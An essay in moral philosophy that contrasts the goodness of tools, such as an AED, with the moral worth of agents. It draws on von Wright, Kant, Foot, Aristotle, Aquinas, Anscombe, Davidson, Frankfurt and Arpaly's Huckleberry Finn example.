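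Goodness still has some connection to choice. Geach thought that people who want a certain kind of thing will normally pick one they think good, and that it would be nonsense to describe a tribe who regularly did the opposite. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made a stricter claim in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He held that nobody can choose an instrument for a purpose while judging it worse for that purpose than another available one. An airport that buys the worse of two AEDs because it is cheaper isn't an exception, since it also has other uses for its money.

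This connection holds only for someone who already has the purpose. A murderer who wants his victim's heart to stay stopped has a reason to fetch the AED with the flat battery, and he can call the charged one good without contradicting himself.

### Instrumental, technical and moral goodness

Von Wright called the goodness of tools instrumental. A thing has instrumental goodness if it serves some purpose well, but it is good of its kind only if that purpose is essential to the kind. A knife with a heavy handle may drive nails very well, which makes it good as a hammer but doesn't make it a good hammer or a good knife.

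He argued that these judgements are true or false, even though they depend on what people want. Suppose a man carving meat says that the sharper of two knives is better. Whether sharpness produces smoother slices is a question of cause and effect, and he may be wrong about it. Smoother slices are better because he wants them smooth. The judgement can also refer to the user, since a knife with a small handle works better for someone with small hands. A man is expressing a liking, rather than judging the knife as an instrument, only when he prefers it for some unrelated reason, such as that it was his grandfather's.

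Von Wright also noticed that English speakers tend to call a tool "poor" when it fails at its purpose and to keep "bad" for one that has an unwanted effect apart from that purpose. A hammer is poor if its handle snaps, but one that drives nails in efficiently and damages the wood may be bad. An AED that failed to recognise a dangerous rhythm would be poor, and one that restarted hearts but burned the rescuers' hands would be bad. So people sometimes judge even tools by standards other than how well they serve their purpose.

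Technical goodness is being good *at* something, as a chess player or a general is. It sometimes depends on instrumental goodness. Doctors are good at medicine largely because they cure people, which is what society needs them to do, and medicine would be a different profession if society didn't. But a chess player can be excellent without being useful. The safety officer's opinion of the willing bystander involves both kinds of goodness, because he thinks she is good at rescuing and that the airport could use her.

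Von Wright didn't regard moral goodness as another form of the same sort. A good act is not good *as an act*, in the way a good knife is good as a knife, because he thought no excellence is peculiar to acts as such. Elsewhere in the book he explained moral goodness through the good and harm that people do, or mean to do, to others. Geach thought "good human act" does work like "good knife", and he argued that it has special importance. Few people need a burglar or a hygrometer, but everyone has to choose how to act, so calling a way of acting good is bound to matter to anyone who hears it. He accepted that a good chess move is a human act but not necessarily a good human act. So on neither view could the safety officer infer that the bystander is a good person just because she is a good rescuer.

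### Where a tool gets its end

These points support an argument about what someone who approves of a tool has and hasn't judged:

1. A tool's function sets the standard for calling it good or poor.
2. Its makers or users decide what that function is.
3. They can give it a function that serves a bad end.
4. So a person who judges that a tool performs its function well has not yet judged whether the end is good.

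A good thumbscrew causes great pain and leaves the prisoner able to talk. A historian can say which of two thumbscrews is better without approving of the use of either. An interrogator could use even an automated external defibrillator, which may seem to have a good end built in, to revive prisoners he hadn't finished with. That use would not make it a worse defibrillator.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, ties tools even more closely to their users. She argues that the function of a hammer is to enable a person to pound in nails. This explains why a good hammer must be light as well as heavy, since the lightness helps the person using it. Even its flat, heavy head is an advantage only to a creature with arms and hands. On her view, everything good is good for someone, but what is good for someone may still serve a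 bad end. In her own example, a steely heart and a steady aim are good for a man who wants to make his living as an assassin, but nobody has to help him acquire them for that reason.

The argument's conclusion assumes that it makes sense to ask whether an end is good. Geach's logic makes this assumption awkward, because he held that nobody can sensibly call an event good or bad without further context. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was simply a bad event. He would have to ask instead whether the murderers acted well. Korsgaard allows people to call an end simply good when they have decided, on reflection, that it is worth bringing about by some right action. The two accounts differ a good deal, but in both the question is for an agent deciding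 what to do, so it arises for the thumbscrew's owner and not for the thumbscrew.

Being valued for its own sake doesn't give a tool an end of its own, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard separated two questions that philosophers often treat as one: whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, and whether its value comes from the thing itself or from another source. She suggested that people might value an enamelled frying pan or a mink coat partly for its own sake, even though it would have no such value if it were useless. Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, denies that a coat can be valuable as an end, but he needn't deny that people value coats that way. Similarly, a man who keeps the AED that saved him on a shelf may come to cherish it for its own sake without giving it an end of its own.

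Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two distinctions but finds both incomplete. A husband may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is neither valuing it for itself nor using it as a means. A thing can also have value that nobody recognizes, since penicillin could have cured infections for thousands of years before anybody valued it. And people can value something in a way that doesn't match its actual value, as when a schemer values a person only as a means to his plans. For the same reason, the safety officer who thinks of the bystander as an asset doesn't turn her into one of the airport's tools.

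### The physician and the poisoner

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually known as the *Groundwork*, Immanuel Kant illustrated the gap between means and ends by comparing the precepts a physician follows to make a patient thoroughly healthy with those a poisoner follows to make sure a victim dies. He held that the two sets of precepts are of equal value in one respect, that each achieves its purpose perfectly. He called such precepts imperatives of skill, and observed that with them "there is no question whether the end is rational and good". He added that because parents can't know what ends their children will one day have, they make sure their children learn all kinds of skills, but often neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth pursuing.

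Kant claims only that the prescriptions are equal, not the two people. Both people might have had the same training, and someone could admire their technical skill while being appalled by one of them. This is part of why Aristotle denied that virtue is a skill.

Kant contrasted skill with the good will, the only thing he thought good without limitation. Allen Wood argues in *The Good Will* that Kant meant a good will is good in every respect, not that nothing else is good, since Kant went on to list other goods. Intelligence, courage and self-control are among these, but they all become harmful in the service of a bad will. Kant remarked that a villain's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. A sharper knife would also make him more dangerous, but nobody would think the knife abominable.

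Kant held that a good will which achieved nothing would still shine "like a jewel", provided it had tried everything in its power. As with Hume's peach tree, resistance to bad luck isn't enough to make the approval moral. More usefully, Kant argued that other causes could have produced all the good effects of an action, including other people's happiness, without the will of a rational being. A swinging bag, for example, could have saved the stranger at the airport. So if there is a kind of goodness that only a rational being can have, it must lie in the principle on which that being acts.

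Kant concluded from this that helping others out of sympathy deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth, because only acting from duty has that. By this standard, the willing bystander's help would have no true moral worth if she acted only out of sympathy for the man on the floor. Most readers find this hard to accept, but the contrast with the poisoner doesn't depend on it. The contrast requires only that we judge a will partly by the ends it adopts, which we can't do with a prescription.

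In a 1786 review of the *Groundwork*, quoted by the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, Hermann Pistorius could not see how anyone could call a thing good if it was good for nothing. He was asking what the will is good for, which is a proper question to ask about a tool. But if a thing is worth having only because it is good for some end, that end must be worth having too, and at some point the question "good for what?" has to stop. This doesn't prove that it stops at the will, since someone might stop at happiness. Kant's answer was that an impartial spectator could take no pleasure in seeing a thoroughly bad person enjoy unbroken prosperity.

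Korsgaard's reading of Kant, as Langton explains it, goes further by claiming that people make things good by choosing them as ends, and that their own worth comes from this power to confer value. Langton rejects this view, though it would offer an attractive contrast between people and tools. Langton's example is Maria von Herbert, a student of Kant's work, who wrote to him in 1791 that she had lost the man she loved. In a later letter she told him that nothing attracted her and that she found herself superfluous. If valuing things gives a person worth, von Herbert's worth would seem to be in danger just when she most needed someone to affirm it. Having ends of one's own is therefore a poor explanation of why a person matters, even if it may be what makes that person open to moral praise and blame.

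### Good roots and good people

The argument about tools relies on somebody having chosen the tool's function. Nobody chose what roots are for, and Foot returned to them in *Natural Goodness* (2001), forty years after "Goodness and Choice". She argued there that moral judgements belong to a form of evaluation that applies only to living things and takes the species' form of life as its standard. Her former student Michael Thompson had argued that one can't recognise an animal as eating without some idea of how its kind feeds itself. Given that background, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Philippa Foot* (2018), only some departures from the norm are defects. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, but a blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head isn't, because it gets on perfectly well without it.

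Foot kept this apart from the goodness a living thing has for us, such as a horse's usefulness for riding, which she called secondary. So she wouldn't have put the AED in the same class as the oak, though she did put human beings there. Human beings depend on one another. In an example quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot a snapshot*, we can't live as we do unless a stranger who finds us asleep will not think it all right to kill us or take the tools we need for the next day's work. A person without justice lacks something human beings need, much as a tree with shallow roots lacks something trees need.

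Foot's view seriously challenges the idea that moral approval differs from approval of fitness because of where the standard comes from. On her view, the standard for a person comes from outside, as a tool's does, because nobody chooses to belong to the human species. It also provides a way, which Geach lacked, to get from "man" to "good man" without treating "man" as the name of a job. Approving of the bystander would then resemble approving of an oak's roots, since people would be judging the bystander as a specimen of the species, however warmly they felt.

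Foot's account of human beings provides much of the reply. She thought that reason brings a "sea change" to the evaluation of our species. Other animals go for the good things they see, while human beings go for what they see *as* good. Being a good human being, unlike being a good oak, therefore involves acting on good reasons, which includes judging whether an end is worth having. John Hacker-Wright, in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, reads her as holding that ethical judgements reflect people's understanding of themselves as rational animals, which they can question and revise. People can also set aside what would count as success for a plant. Foot thought that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being but that choosing not to have them need not be. She also argued that a farm boy from the Sudetenland acted rationally when he chose execution over service in the SS.

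The reply restores the distinction in a different form, based on what the standard covers. The distinction can't depend on whether a standard comes from outside or people invent it for themselves, because human beings no more invented their need for justice than oaks invented their need for water. Someone can call a man a good poisoner without judging whether he ought to poison anyone, but calling him a good human being includes a judgment of his choice of ends. The same reasoning suggests that having a maker doesn't by itself settle which kind of appraisal applies, so a machine with designed ends would need separate argument.

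Some philosophers doubt that modern biology recognises the forms of life that Foot's account needs. Her defenders answer that biologists already rely on them whenever they identify an organism as alive. Even if the defenders are right, her account faces a further difficulty about blame. Foot held that a defect of will, unlike most natural defects, is attributable to the person who has it. But a man brought up by thieves may have had bad luck, just as a blighted sapling has, and his ability to respond to reasons doesn't yet explain why he deserves blame for responding badly.

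The account does explain what is wrong with the paid bystander, no matter how dependable the reward makes him. On Foot's view, his fault is that he didn't treat a man's dying in front of him as a reason to act.

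## What deliberate choice adds to skill

The paid bystander handles the AED as competently as the willing one, so his fault isn't a lack of skill. Aristotle explained what virtue needs besides competence in the second book of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, while solving a puzzle about moral education. He held that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. But anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already, just as anyone who writes correctly already knows grammar.

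Aristotle replied that this isn't true even of grammar. A person can write a correct sentence by chance or at somebody else's suggestion, and is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from their own knowledge. Similarly, many people who use an AED lack a paramedic's skill but do what a paramedic would do by following the device's spoken instructions on where to put the pads and when to stand back.

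Someone who is judging only the sentence can ignore all this, because a lucky guess may be perfectly grammatical. Aristotle thought that the products of a craft have their goodness in themselves, so it is enough for them to have certain qualities. An act can have all the outward qualities of a just act without the agent having acted justly. For that, the agent must also meet three conditions:

1. They know what they are doing.
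2. They choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
3. They act from a firm and unchangeable character.

Craft requires only the knowledge. For virtue, he added, knowledge has little or no weight and the other conditions count for everything.

The passenger who knocked the switch doesn't meet Aristotle's conditions, because he didn't know what he was doing. The paid bystander knows what he is doing and chooses to do it, but for the money. Whether the willing bystander meets the condition about character depends on the rest of her life. That condition may seem too strict for deciding whether someone deserves credit for a single gift, but Aristotle was describing what it takes to act as a generous person acts.

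The willing bystander fetches the AED so that a man will live, not for the sake of fetching it. The phrase "for its own sake" therefore makes more sense as a contrast with people who do the right thing for some unrelated reason. Aristotle later gave the example of people who do what the law requires unwillingly or out of ignorance. The bystander chooses to fetch the AED because it is a way of saving a dying man, which is also what makes the act good.

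### Making and acting

Aristotle based the difference between craft and virtue on the difference between making and acting. A builder works for the sake of the house, but good action is its own end. Craft is a reasoned capacity to make things, and practical wisdom is a reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. Someone with practical wisdom deliberates well about living well in general, not just about health or strength.

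The distinction between making and acting is more useful for separating two aspects of an activity than for sorting activities into two groups. The bystander's rescue looks like making because it has a product, a beating heart, and it looks like acting because she did it when she could have walked on. Her rescue was good as making if it was the sort of procedure that restarts hearts, and good as an action if helping this man, given the burden on her, was a good thing to do. The safety officer who wants someone like her near every gate is thinking only about the rescue as making.

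The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas also distinguished making from doing in *The Distinctions Among the Intellectual Virtues*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. Making acts on outside matter, as cutting and building do, while doing remains within the agent, as seeing and willing do. Taken literally, this would count most of the rescue as making. His contrast between having an ability and using it is more helpful. A craft gives someone only the ability to do good work. Prudence, his name for practical wisdom, also concerns how people use their abilities, which depends on what they want.

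Aquinas concluded that a craftsman, as a craftsman, earns praise for the quality of his work and not for the will with which he does it. He compared the craftsman to a geometer, whose proof is equally good whether he is cheerful or angry. Praising a craftsman this way means approving of him for fitness, as we would a well-made tool. Aquinas also thought that justice, a moral virtue and not part of the craft, inclines a craftsman to work reliably, so customers have reason to care about his will too.

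### The deliberate mistake

Aristotle also gave a test for telling craft from virtue. In a craft, someone who makes a mistake willingly is preferable to someone who makes it unwillingly, but in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true.

Suppose two doctors each see a patient who is having a heart attack, tell him he has indigestion and send him home. One has misread the patient's ECG, while the other has read it correctly but wants the patient to die so that he can inherit the patient's house. The second doctor is the better diagnostician, since he had to know the right diagnosis to be sure of giving a wrong one, but he is morally much worse.

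The two doctors said the same words with the same result, so nobody could tell them apart by examining the diagnosis. The murderous doctor is worse because of what he wanted the mistake for, not simply because he made it deliberately. A third doctor might deliberately write "indigestion" beside the same trace to see whether her students object, and nobody would think less of her skill or her character. The murderous doctor can be a skilled diagnostician whatever he uses his skill for, but he can't have practical wisdom if he would put it to bad use.

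Aquinas explained this by comparing ends with the first principles of a science. Scientific knowledge depends on grasping the right principles, and prudence depends on wanting the right ends. Craft doesn't require good desires, so bad desires can't detract from it.

In another article of the *Summa*, *Whether a human action deserves praise or blame*, Aquinas applied the same idea to blame. We blame a craftsman as a craftsman when he misses the particular end he aimed at, and as a man when he deliberately makes something bad and deceives someone with it. The mistaken doctor is open to blame as a doctor, and the murderous doctor as a man. A craftsman who intends to produce something bad but produces something good has therefore also failed at his craft, as Aquinas noted. By this standard, the man in Seneca's story who tried to kill a tyrant but cured his tumour failed as a swordsman.

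The murderous doctor can still be called good at medicine in one sense, even though a hospital that learned the truth would dismiss him long before it dismissed his mistaken colleague. A doctor's job includes loyalty to patients as well as skill, and he has failed in loyalty. Aquinas held instead that a craftsman who makes something bad is acting against his craft and not exercising it. On that view, the murderous doctor has stopped practising medicine, though he still has the knowledge.

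An AED can't make a deliberate mistake. If a technician sets one to ignore a dangerous rhythm during a training exercise, the technician makes the deliberate mistake. An AED that ignores the rhythm when nobody has set it to do so is faulty.

### Wishing for ends and choosing means

Aristotle's account of choice has an obvious gap if what matters is the end for which someone uses a skill, because he held that we wish for ends but deliberate about means and choose them. For example, we wish to be healthy, and we choose the acts that will make us healthy. We can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, or for something we can't affect, such as a particular athlete's victory, but we can't choose either.

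Aristotle described deliberation as working backwards from an end, much as a geometer analyses a construction. The willing bystander wants the stranger to live. For that, his heart must start beating properly, which requires a shock, which requires an AED, and there is one by the gate. Her reasoning ends at the gate, so she goes there first. She doesn't deliberate about the end itself, just as a doctor, in Aristotle's example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal.

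The paid bystander can reason in the same way once he has thought of the reward, and so can a poisoner. So if deliberate choice concerns only means, it looks like another skill. Aristotle called this sort of skill cleverness, the ability to hit whatever target one has set. He thought it deserved praise if the target was noble and was mere smartness if the target was bad. In a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a 1994 book by the American philosopher Henry Richardson, Garver writes that if people deliberate only about means, their choice of means seems to be "rational but amoral".

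Many scholars have replied that Aristotle did allow deliberation about ends. The Greek phrase usually translated as "means" refers more literally to things "toward" an end, and these might include deciding what the end amounts to. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, surveys this reading before arguing against it. The British philosopher David Wiggins, one of the reading's best-known defenders, used the example of wanting to have an amusing evening. Someone with this end can't start looking for means to it until they have some idea of what would amuse them.

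Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found evidence for the reading in Aristotle's remark that choices distinguish characters better than actions do. If choice concerned only efficient means, it would mainly show how clever someone was. Wiggins argued that choice reveals character because it relates to different specifications of the human end. A self-indulgent man's choices show what he wrongly takes a good life to be.

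Specifying an end could still be arbitrary. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argued that a person can avoid this by looking for the specification that best fits their other ends. Suppose the willing bystander is travelling with her small son. She wants to help people in danger and to keep him safe, and these ends conflict as long as both are vague. She might decide that she ought to help whenever she can without leaving him alone, and hand him to the woman at the desk before she runs. She has then worked out what helping people requires of her, as well as a way to do it. Richardson extended the account to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake.

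This reading also explains how someone can choose an act for its own sake even though we choose only means. The rescue can be part of living well, not just a means to it, just as going for a run is part of getting exercise.

Cammack objects that if deciding what counts as an end is one of the things "toward" the end, there is no longer any difference between ends and the things toward them, a difference Aristotle relied on repeatedly. She also notes that he never used the verb for "deliberate" about his own inquiries into happiness, which he described as considering, examining or defining it. For him, deliberation was only one kind of reasoning, the kind concerned with what is in our power to do. People can therefore reason about their ends without deliberating about them.

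Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, raises a different difficulty for Wiggins. If each virtue is part of the ultimate end, we have no higher end to appeal to when two virtues conflict. Crifasi prefers a reading on which we use practical wisdom to judge how to realise a virtue in particular circumstances.

The dispute matters less to the two bystanders than to interpreters of Aristotle. Wiggins and Cammack both think that people can reason about what a good life consists of, and they disagree mainly about whether Aristotle would have called this deliberation. A choice of means can also be judged on more than its efficiency. Cammack thinks that, for Aristotle, bad people want much the same things as everyone else but choose bad means to them. The murderous doctor has an ordinary desire to be comfortably off, but he chooses a wicked means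 to it when he kills a patient.

### Whether anyone can choose an ultimate end

Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that people can rationally choose even the things they pursue for their own sake. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. She decides to become a surgeon because she wants something to pursue, and comes to pursue surgery as an end in itself. She achieves her original goal once she settles on a career, so it isn't her reason for continuing as a surgeon. Schmidtz calls the goal of acquiring other goals a "maieutic" end, after Socrates' comparison of his method to midwifery.

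The argument relies on a distinction between a reason for adopting an end and a reason for pursuing it. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. By contrast, a maieutic end, which leads a person to adopt another end, can disappear without affecting the end it produced.

Kate presumably didn't choose to want something to live for. Schmidtz accepts that some ends are unchosen, such as survival and being good at what we do. He also largely agrees with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt that nobody can assess possible ends without already caring about something. But he compares these starting points to launching pads, which a rocket leaves behind. People begin with a bare instinct to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to survive, and surviving allows them to pursue those things.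 In the end they have reasons both to pursue those things and to survive, which they first sought only by instinct.

Even if this works, it shows only that an ultimate end can be rational. A young man who is miserable until he discovers a talent for blackmail has also found something to live for. Schmidtz set out to show how a choice of ends could be rational, not how it could be good, so his account needn't distinguish Kate from the blackmailer. But the blackmailer's case does show that choosing one's ends isn't enough to earn moral approval. It may not be necessary either, since Schmidtz points out that people often grow into their commitments gradually, as when they come to love someone. The willing bystander may have come to care about strangers in the same way.

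Aristotle considered the possibility that nobody chooses their ultimate ends. Perhaps everyone pursues what appears good to them, and what appears good depends on a natural gift, like good eyesight. He replied first that people are partly responsible for their characters, because they formed them by acting. An unjust man can't become just by wishing to, as a man who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but both could have acted otherwise at the start. He also replied that even if nature fixes people's ends, the good and the bad both act voluntarily in pursuing them, so vice is as voluntary as virtue.

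The second reply shows that if virtue is voluntary then vice is too, but not that either is voluntary. The first reply works best for people who had some control over their early habits, and Aristotle himself thought that the habits we form from our youth make "all the difference". It would therefore be unwise to rest moral approval on the claim that the willing bystander chose her ultimate ends. If she didn't, they came from elsewhere, as the AED's function did. But unlike the AED, she wants what she aims at and can weigh it against other things.

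### Acting without deliberating

Aristotle said that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, which would include the traveller's impulsive dash for the AED. Yet he also said that it is braver to be fearless in a sudden alarm than in a danger one has foreseen, because a sudden response owes more to character and less to preparation. So the impulsive traveller may show a better character than the willing bystander, who stopped to think.

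One solution is that the traveller made the relevant choices earlier, while forming the habit of helping people. Another is that someone can act for a reason without thinking it through first, as long as they really are acting on it. The second solution lets more people qualify for credit, but creatures that never deliberate could qualify too.

Aristotle held that children and animals act voluntarily but don't choose. He thought a wounded beast that charges its attacker isn't brave, because pain drives it on and it doesn't foresee the danger. Its spirit would become courage only if choice and the right motive were added. He credited children and animals with natural dispositions that resemble the virtues, but thought these harmful without reason to guide them, just as a strong body without sight may fall heavily. On this view, Seneca's lion didn't choose to protect its keeper, though it may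 have done so voluntarily, which is more than Seneca allowed.

### What makes an act intentional

Deliberation about what to do normally ends in an intention. *Practical Deliberation Is Normative* defines it by its aim of settling what to do, which people do by forming an intention. But the impulsive traveller also acts intentionally, so intention can't simply be the result of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a family of theories about what distinguishes full-fledged action from "mere behavior". Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Harry Frankfurt offer different ways to draw such a line.

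The British philosopher Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that intentional acts are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer would give a reason for acting. "To save his life" is such an answer. Someone who answers "For no particular reason" also accepts the question. The passenger with the swinging bag would reject it by saying "I didn't know I was doing that."

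The same movement can be intentional under one description and not under another. Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a house's supply. If he is trying to kill the people inside, he is intentionally moving his arm, working the pump and poisoning them. Anscombe held that an employee who knew about the poison and cared only about his usual pay would be pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally, though he would still be doing something terrible. The paid bystander's case is different because his plan fails unless the stranger lives.

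Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The willing bystander doesn't need to watch her hands to know that she is trying to save someone, though she might discover by looking that she is kneeling on his scarf. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with a list made by a detective following him. If both wrote "butter" but the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his list, but the shopper can't correct his mistake by changing his own. An intention is like the shopper's list, because when someone's actions don't match it, the mistake is in the actions.

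An ordinary adult passes Anscombe's test. An AED's software has something in common with the shopping list, since engineers will repair a device that fails to follow it. But if someone asks why the device gave a shock, the reasons for acting belong to the people who designed or used it. A dog that sees its owner collapse and barks at a neighbour's door until she comes is a harder case, because it can't answer the question "Why?". But Anscombe was willing to ascribe intentions to animals that can't express them, such as a cat stalking a bird, so the dog qualifies. An inability to answer therefore can't be what excludes the AED. The difference must be that the dog perceives and wants things.

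Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that someone acts for a reason when a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind together cause the action. The willing bystander wants to save the stranger and believes that using the AED will do it. The attitude and belief must cause the action because people can have a reason without acting on it. If she also knows about the reward and would like the money, she has the paid bystander's reason as well as her own. She still differs from him because her wish for the money didn't cause her to act.

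The want and belief also have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. He imagined a climber who wants to be free of the weight of another man on his rope and believes he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His want and belief have made the other man fall, but the climber didn't drop him intentionally.

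Whether an AED meets Davidson's conditions depends on what counts as a want or a belief. It responds to a heart rhythm much as a smoke alarm responds to smoke, and few people would say that a smoke alarm wants anything. Davidson would have excluded the dog as well, because he held that only creatures with language have beliefs. He thought that having a belief requires some grasp of the possibility of being mistaken. That is hard to accept about a dog that runs to the neighbour's front door, gets no reply and tries the back door. But someone can accept Davidson's account of action without his account of belief, and then the dog probably meets the conditions and the AED probably doesn't.

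In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt mainly asked what makes someone a person. He allowed that animals have desires, but thought that only human beings seem to have desires about their desires. For him, the most important of these is wanting to act on a particular desire. An addict who hates his addiction wants the drug, but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on.

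On Frankfurt's account, wanting to have a desire isn't enough to make someone a person. He imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but who doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug.

An AED isn't even a wanton, because it has no desires. It may test its own battery every day, but a process that checks another process isn't a desire about a desire. The dog that runs next door may want both to fetch help and to stay with its owner, but on Frankfurt's view it is a wanton because it has no preference about which impulse should prevail. An adult usually has such preferences, though Frankfurt thought that some adults might be wantons too.

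Critics have asked why a desire should have special authority just because it is about another desire. The addict might also have a view about his hatred of his addiction, and then a view about that view, with no obvious place to stop. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one of their desires. But as he later argued in writing about ultimate ends, that commitment may itself depend on things the person never chose to care about.

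The murderous doctor meets all three philosophers' conditions. He knows why he told his patient that it was indigestion, he acted on a want and a belief, and he may be content to be the sort of man who would kill for a house. He is a proper object of blame partly because he meets these conditions, whereas an AED that failed the same patient would only need repair.

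## Whether intention changes the act or only the agent's credit

The murderous doctor did something wrong, and he is also to blame for it. His intention explains the blame, but it may not explain why the act was wrong, since a doctor who has read an ECG correctly ought to treat the patient whatever he hopes to inherit. To separate wrongness from blame, philosophers describe people who do the same thing, with the same result, for different reasons. They disagree about which reasons earn credit, and about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

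### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork*, Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper does what duty requires but that his honesty has no moral worth. In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly challenges the explanation that it lacks worth because he would cheat the child as soon as cheating became profitable. She imagines a world where an invisible hand ensures that the profitable thing is always right. The shopkeeper would never cheat anyone there, but he still wouldn't deserve moral credit. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to be reading a fine novel.

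Arpaly's own explanation is that the shopkeeper's reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. She holds that people deserve moral praise for a right act if they did it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons. Someone who keeps helping others through a severe depression deserves more praise than someone who donates when a charity happens to phone, but only if their credit card is within easy reach. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) defends a similar view, that an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it match the reasons why the agent ought to do it.

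### Huckleberry Finn

Neither account requires the agent to believe the act is right. Arpaly's main example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned from everyone around him that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to report him. When the chance comes, he finds he can't, and he concludes that he is too weak to be good.

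Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the story to philosophers, thought that Huck was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly argues that Huck may have had a better motive, because on the raft he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. He has never thought this through, and he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. If seeing Jim as a person stops Huck from turning him in, Huck is acting for the reason that makes it right to protect Jim.

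An agent's credit also depends on how deeply they care. Joseph Göbbels had attacks of pity for the victims of the Nazis, but he regarded them as weakness of will and overcame them fairly easily. Suppose he once let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany because he was too tired to resist the feeling. Arpaly thinks he would have earned almost no credit, even if his reason was the same as Huck Finn's.

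Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, argues that Huck's act has no moral worth either:

1. An act lacks moral worth if the agent did the right thing by accident.
2. People do a certain kind of thing by accident if they have no idea that they are doing it.
3. Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing.
4. So Huck does the right thing by accident, and his act lacks moral worth.

Arpaly accepts the first premise and insists on the third, because otherwise Huck would not be a counterexample to Kant. Johnson King supports the second with the example of a dancer who, while improvising, unknowingly spells out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore. The dancer chose the movements that make up the message, but she still sent it by accident.

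The example makes it plausible that Huck did the right thing by accident. But he didn't help Jim by accident, and readers seem to admire him for that. The dancer has no interest in the poem, whereas Huck cares about Jim. Johnson King can accept much of this. She agrees that Huck is praiseworthy in some way, but thinks philosophers have confused admiration for his character with credit for acting rightly.

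She also points out that, on a natural reading of the novel, Huck has some inkling that he is doing right, in which case he is no problem for Kant. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, similarly asks whether philosophers have correctly identified the motives in the story. Philosophers can still make their argument with an invented Huck who has no such inkling, but then they can't draw on everything that readers feel about Twain's Huck.

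### Knowing or trying to do right

On Johnson King's own account, an act has moral worth when someone tries to do the right thing, because it is right, and succeeds. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* (2016), requires the agent to be concerned to do what is right and to know that the act is right. Both accounts deny credit to the shopkeeper but give it to people who rely on moral advice, who may know what they should do without knowing why. Sliwa argued in *Praise without Perfection* that such people are a problem for accounts like Arpaly's, which must either deny them praise or become so permissive that unsavoury characters get credit for acting wrongly.

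Requiring knowledge for moral worth seems too strong. Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, describes two people who text a rabbi with moral questions. The rabbi answers one of them. The other gets a reply from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and happens to give the answer the rabbi would have given. Only the first person knows what is right, but both act on true beliefs that they have good grounds for. Sinhababu concludes that their acts have equal moral worth. A theft that neither of them knows about seems to be no reason to praise the second person less.

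Arpaly offers a counterexample to the idea that trying to do right is enough to earn credit. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing a fellow Jew is wrong but that killing people in general is not. He badly wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He tries to do right and succeeds, but Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her. Johnson King thinks we should assess motives, actions and beliefs separately, so she could say that Ron deserves some credit for his effort and none for his beliefs. Still, few people would want to congratulate him on sparing Tamara.

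Accounts that credit an agent for acting on the reasons that make an act right also face a difficulty. Singh, in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality*, gives the example of Anna, who must either tell a friend a painful truth or lie to spare her feelings. Anna cares deeply about truthfulness and not at all about her friend's feelings, so she tells the truth without hesitating. This turns out to be the right choice, and for the reason she acted on. But she would have told the truth even if it had mattered much less and the pain had been much greater.

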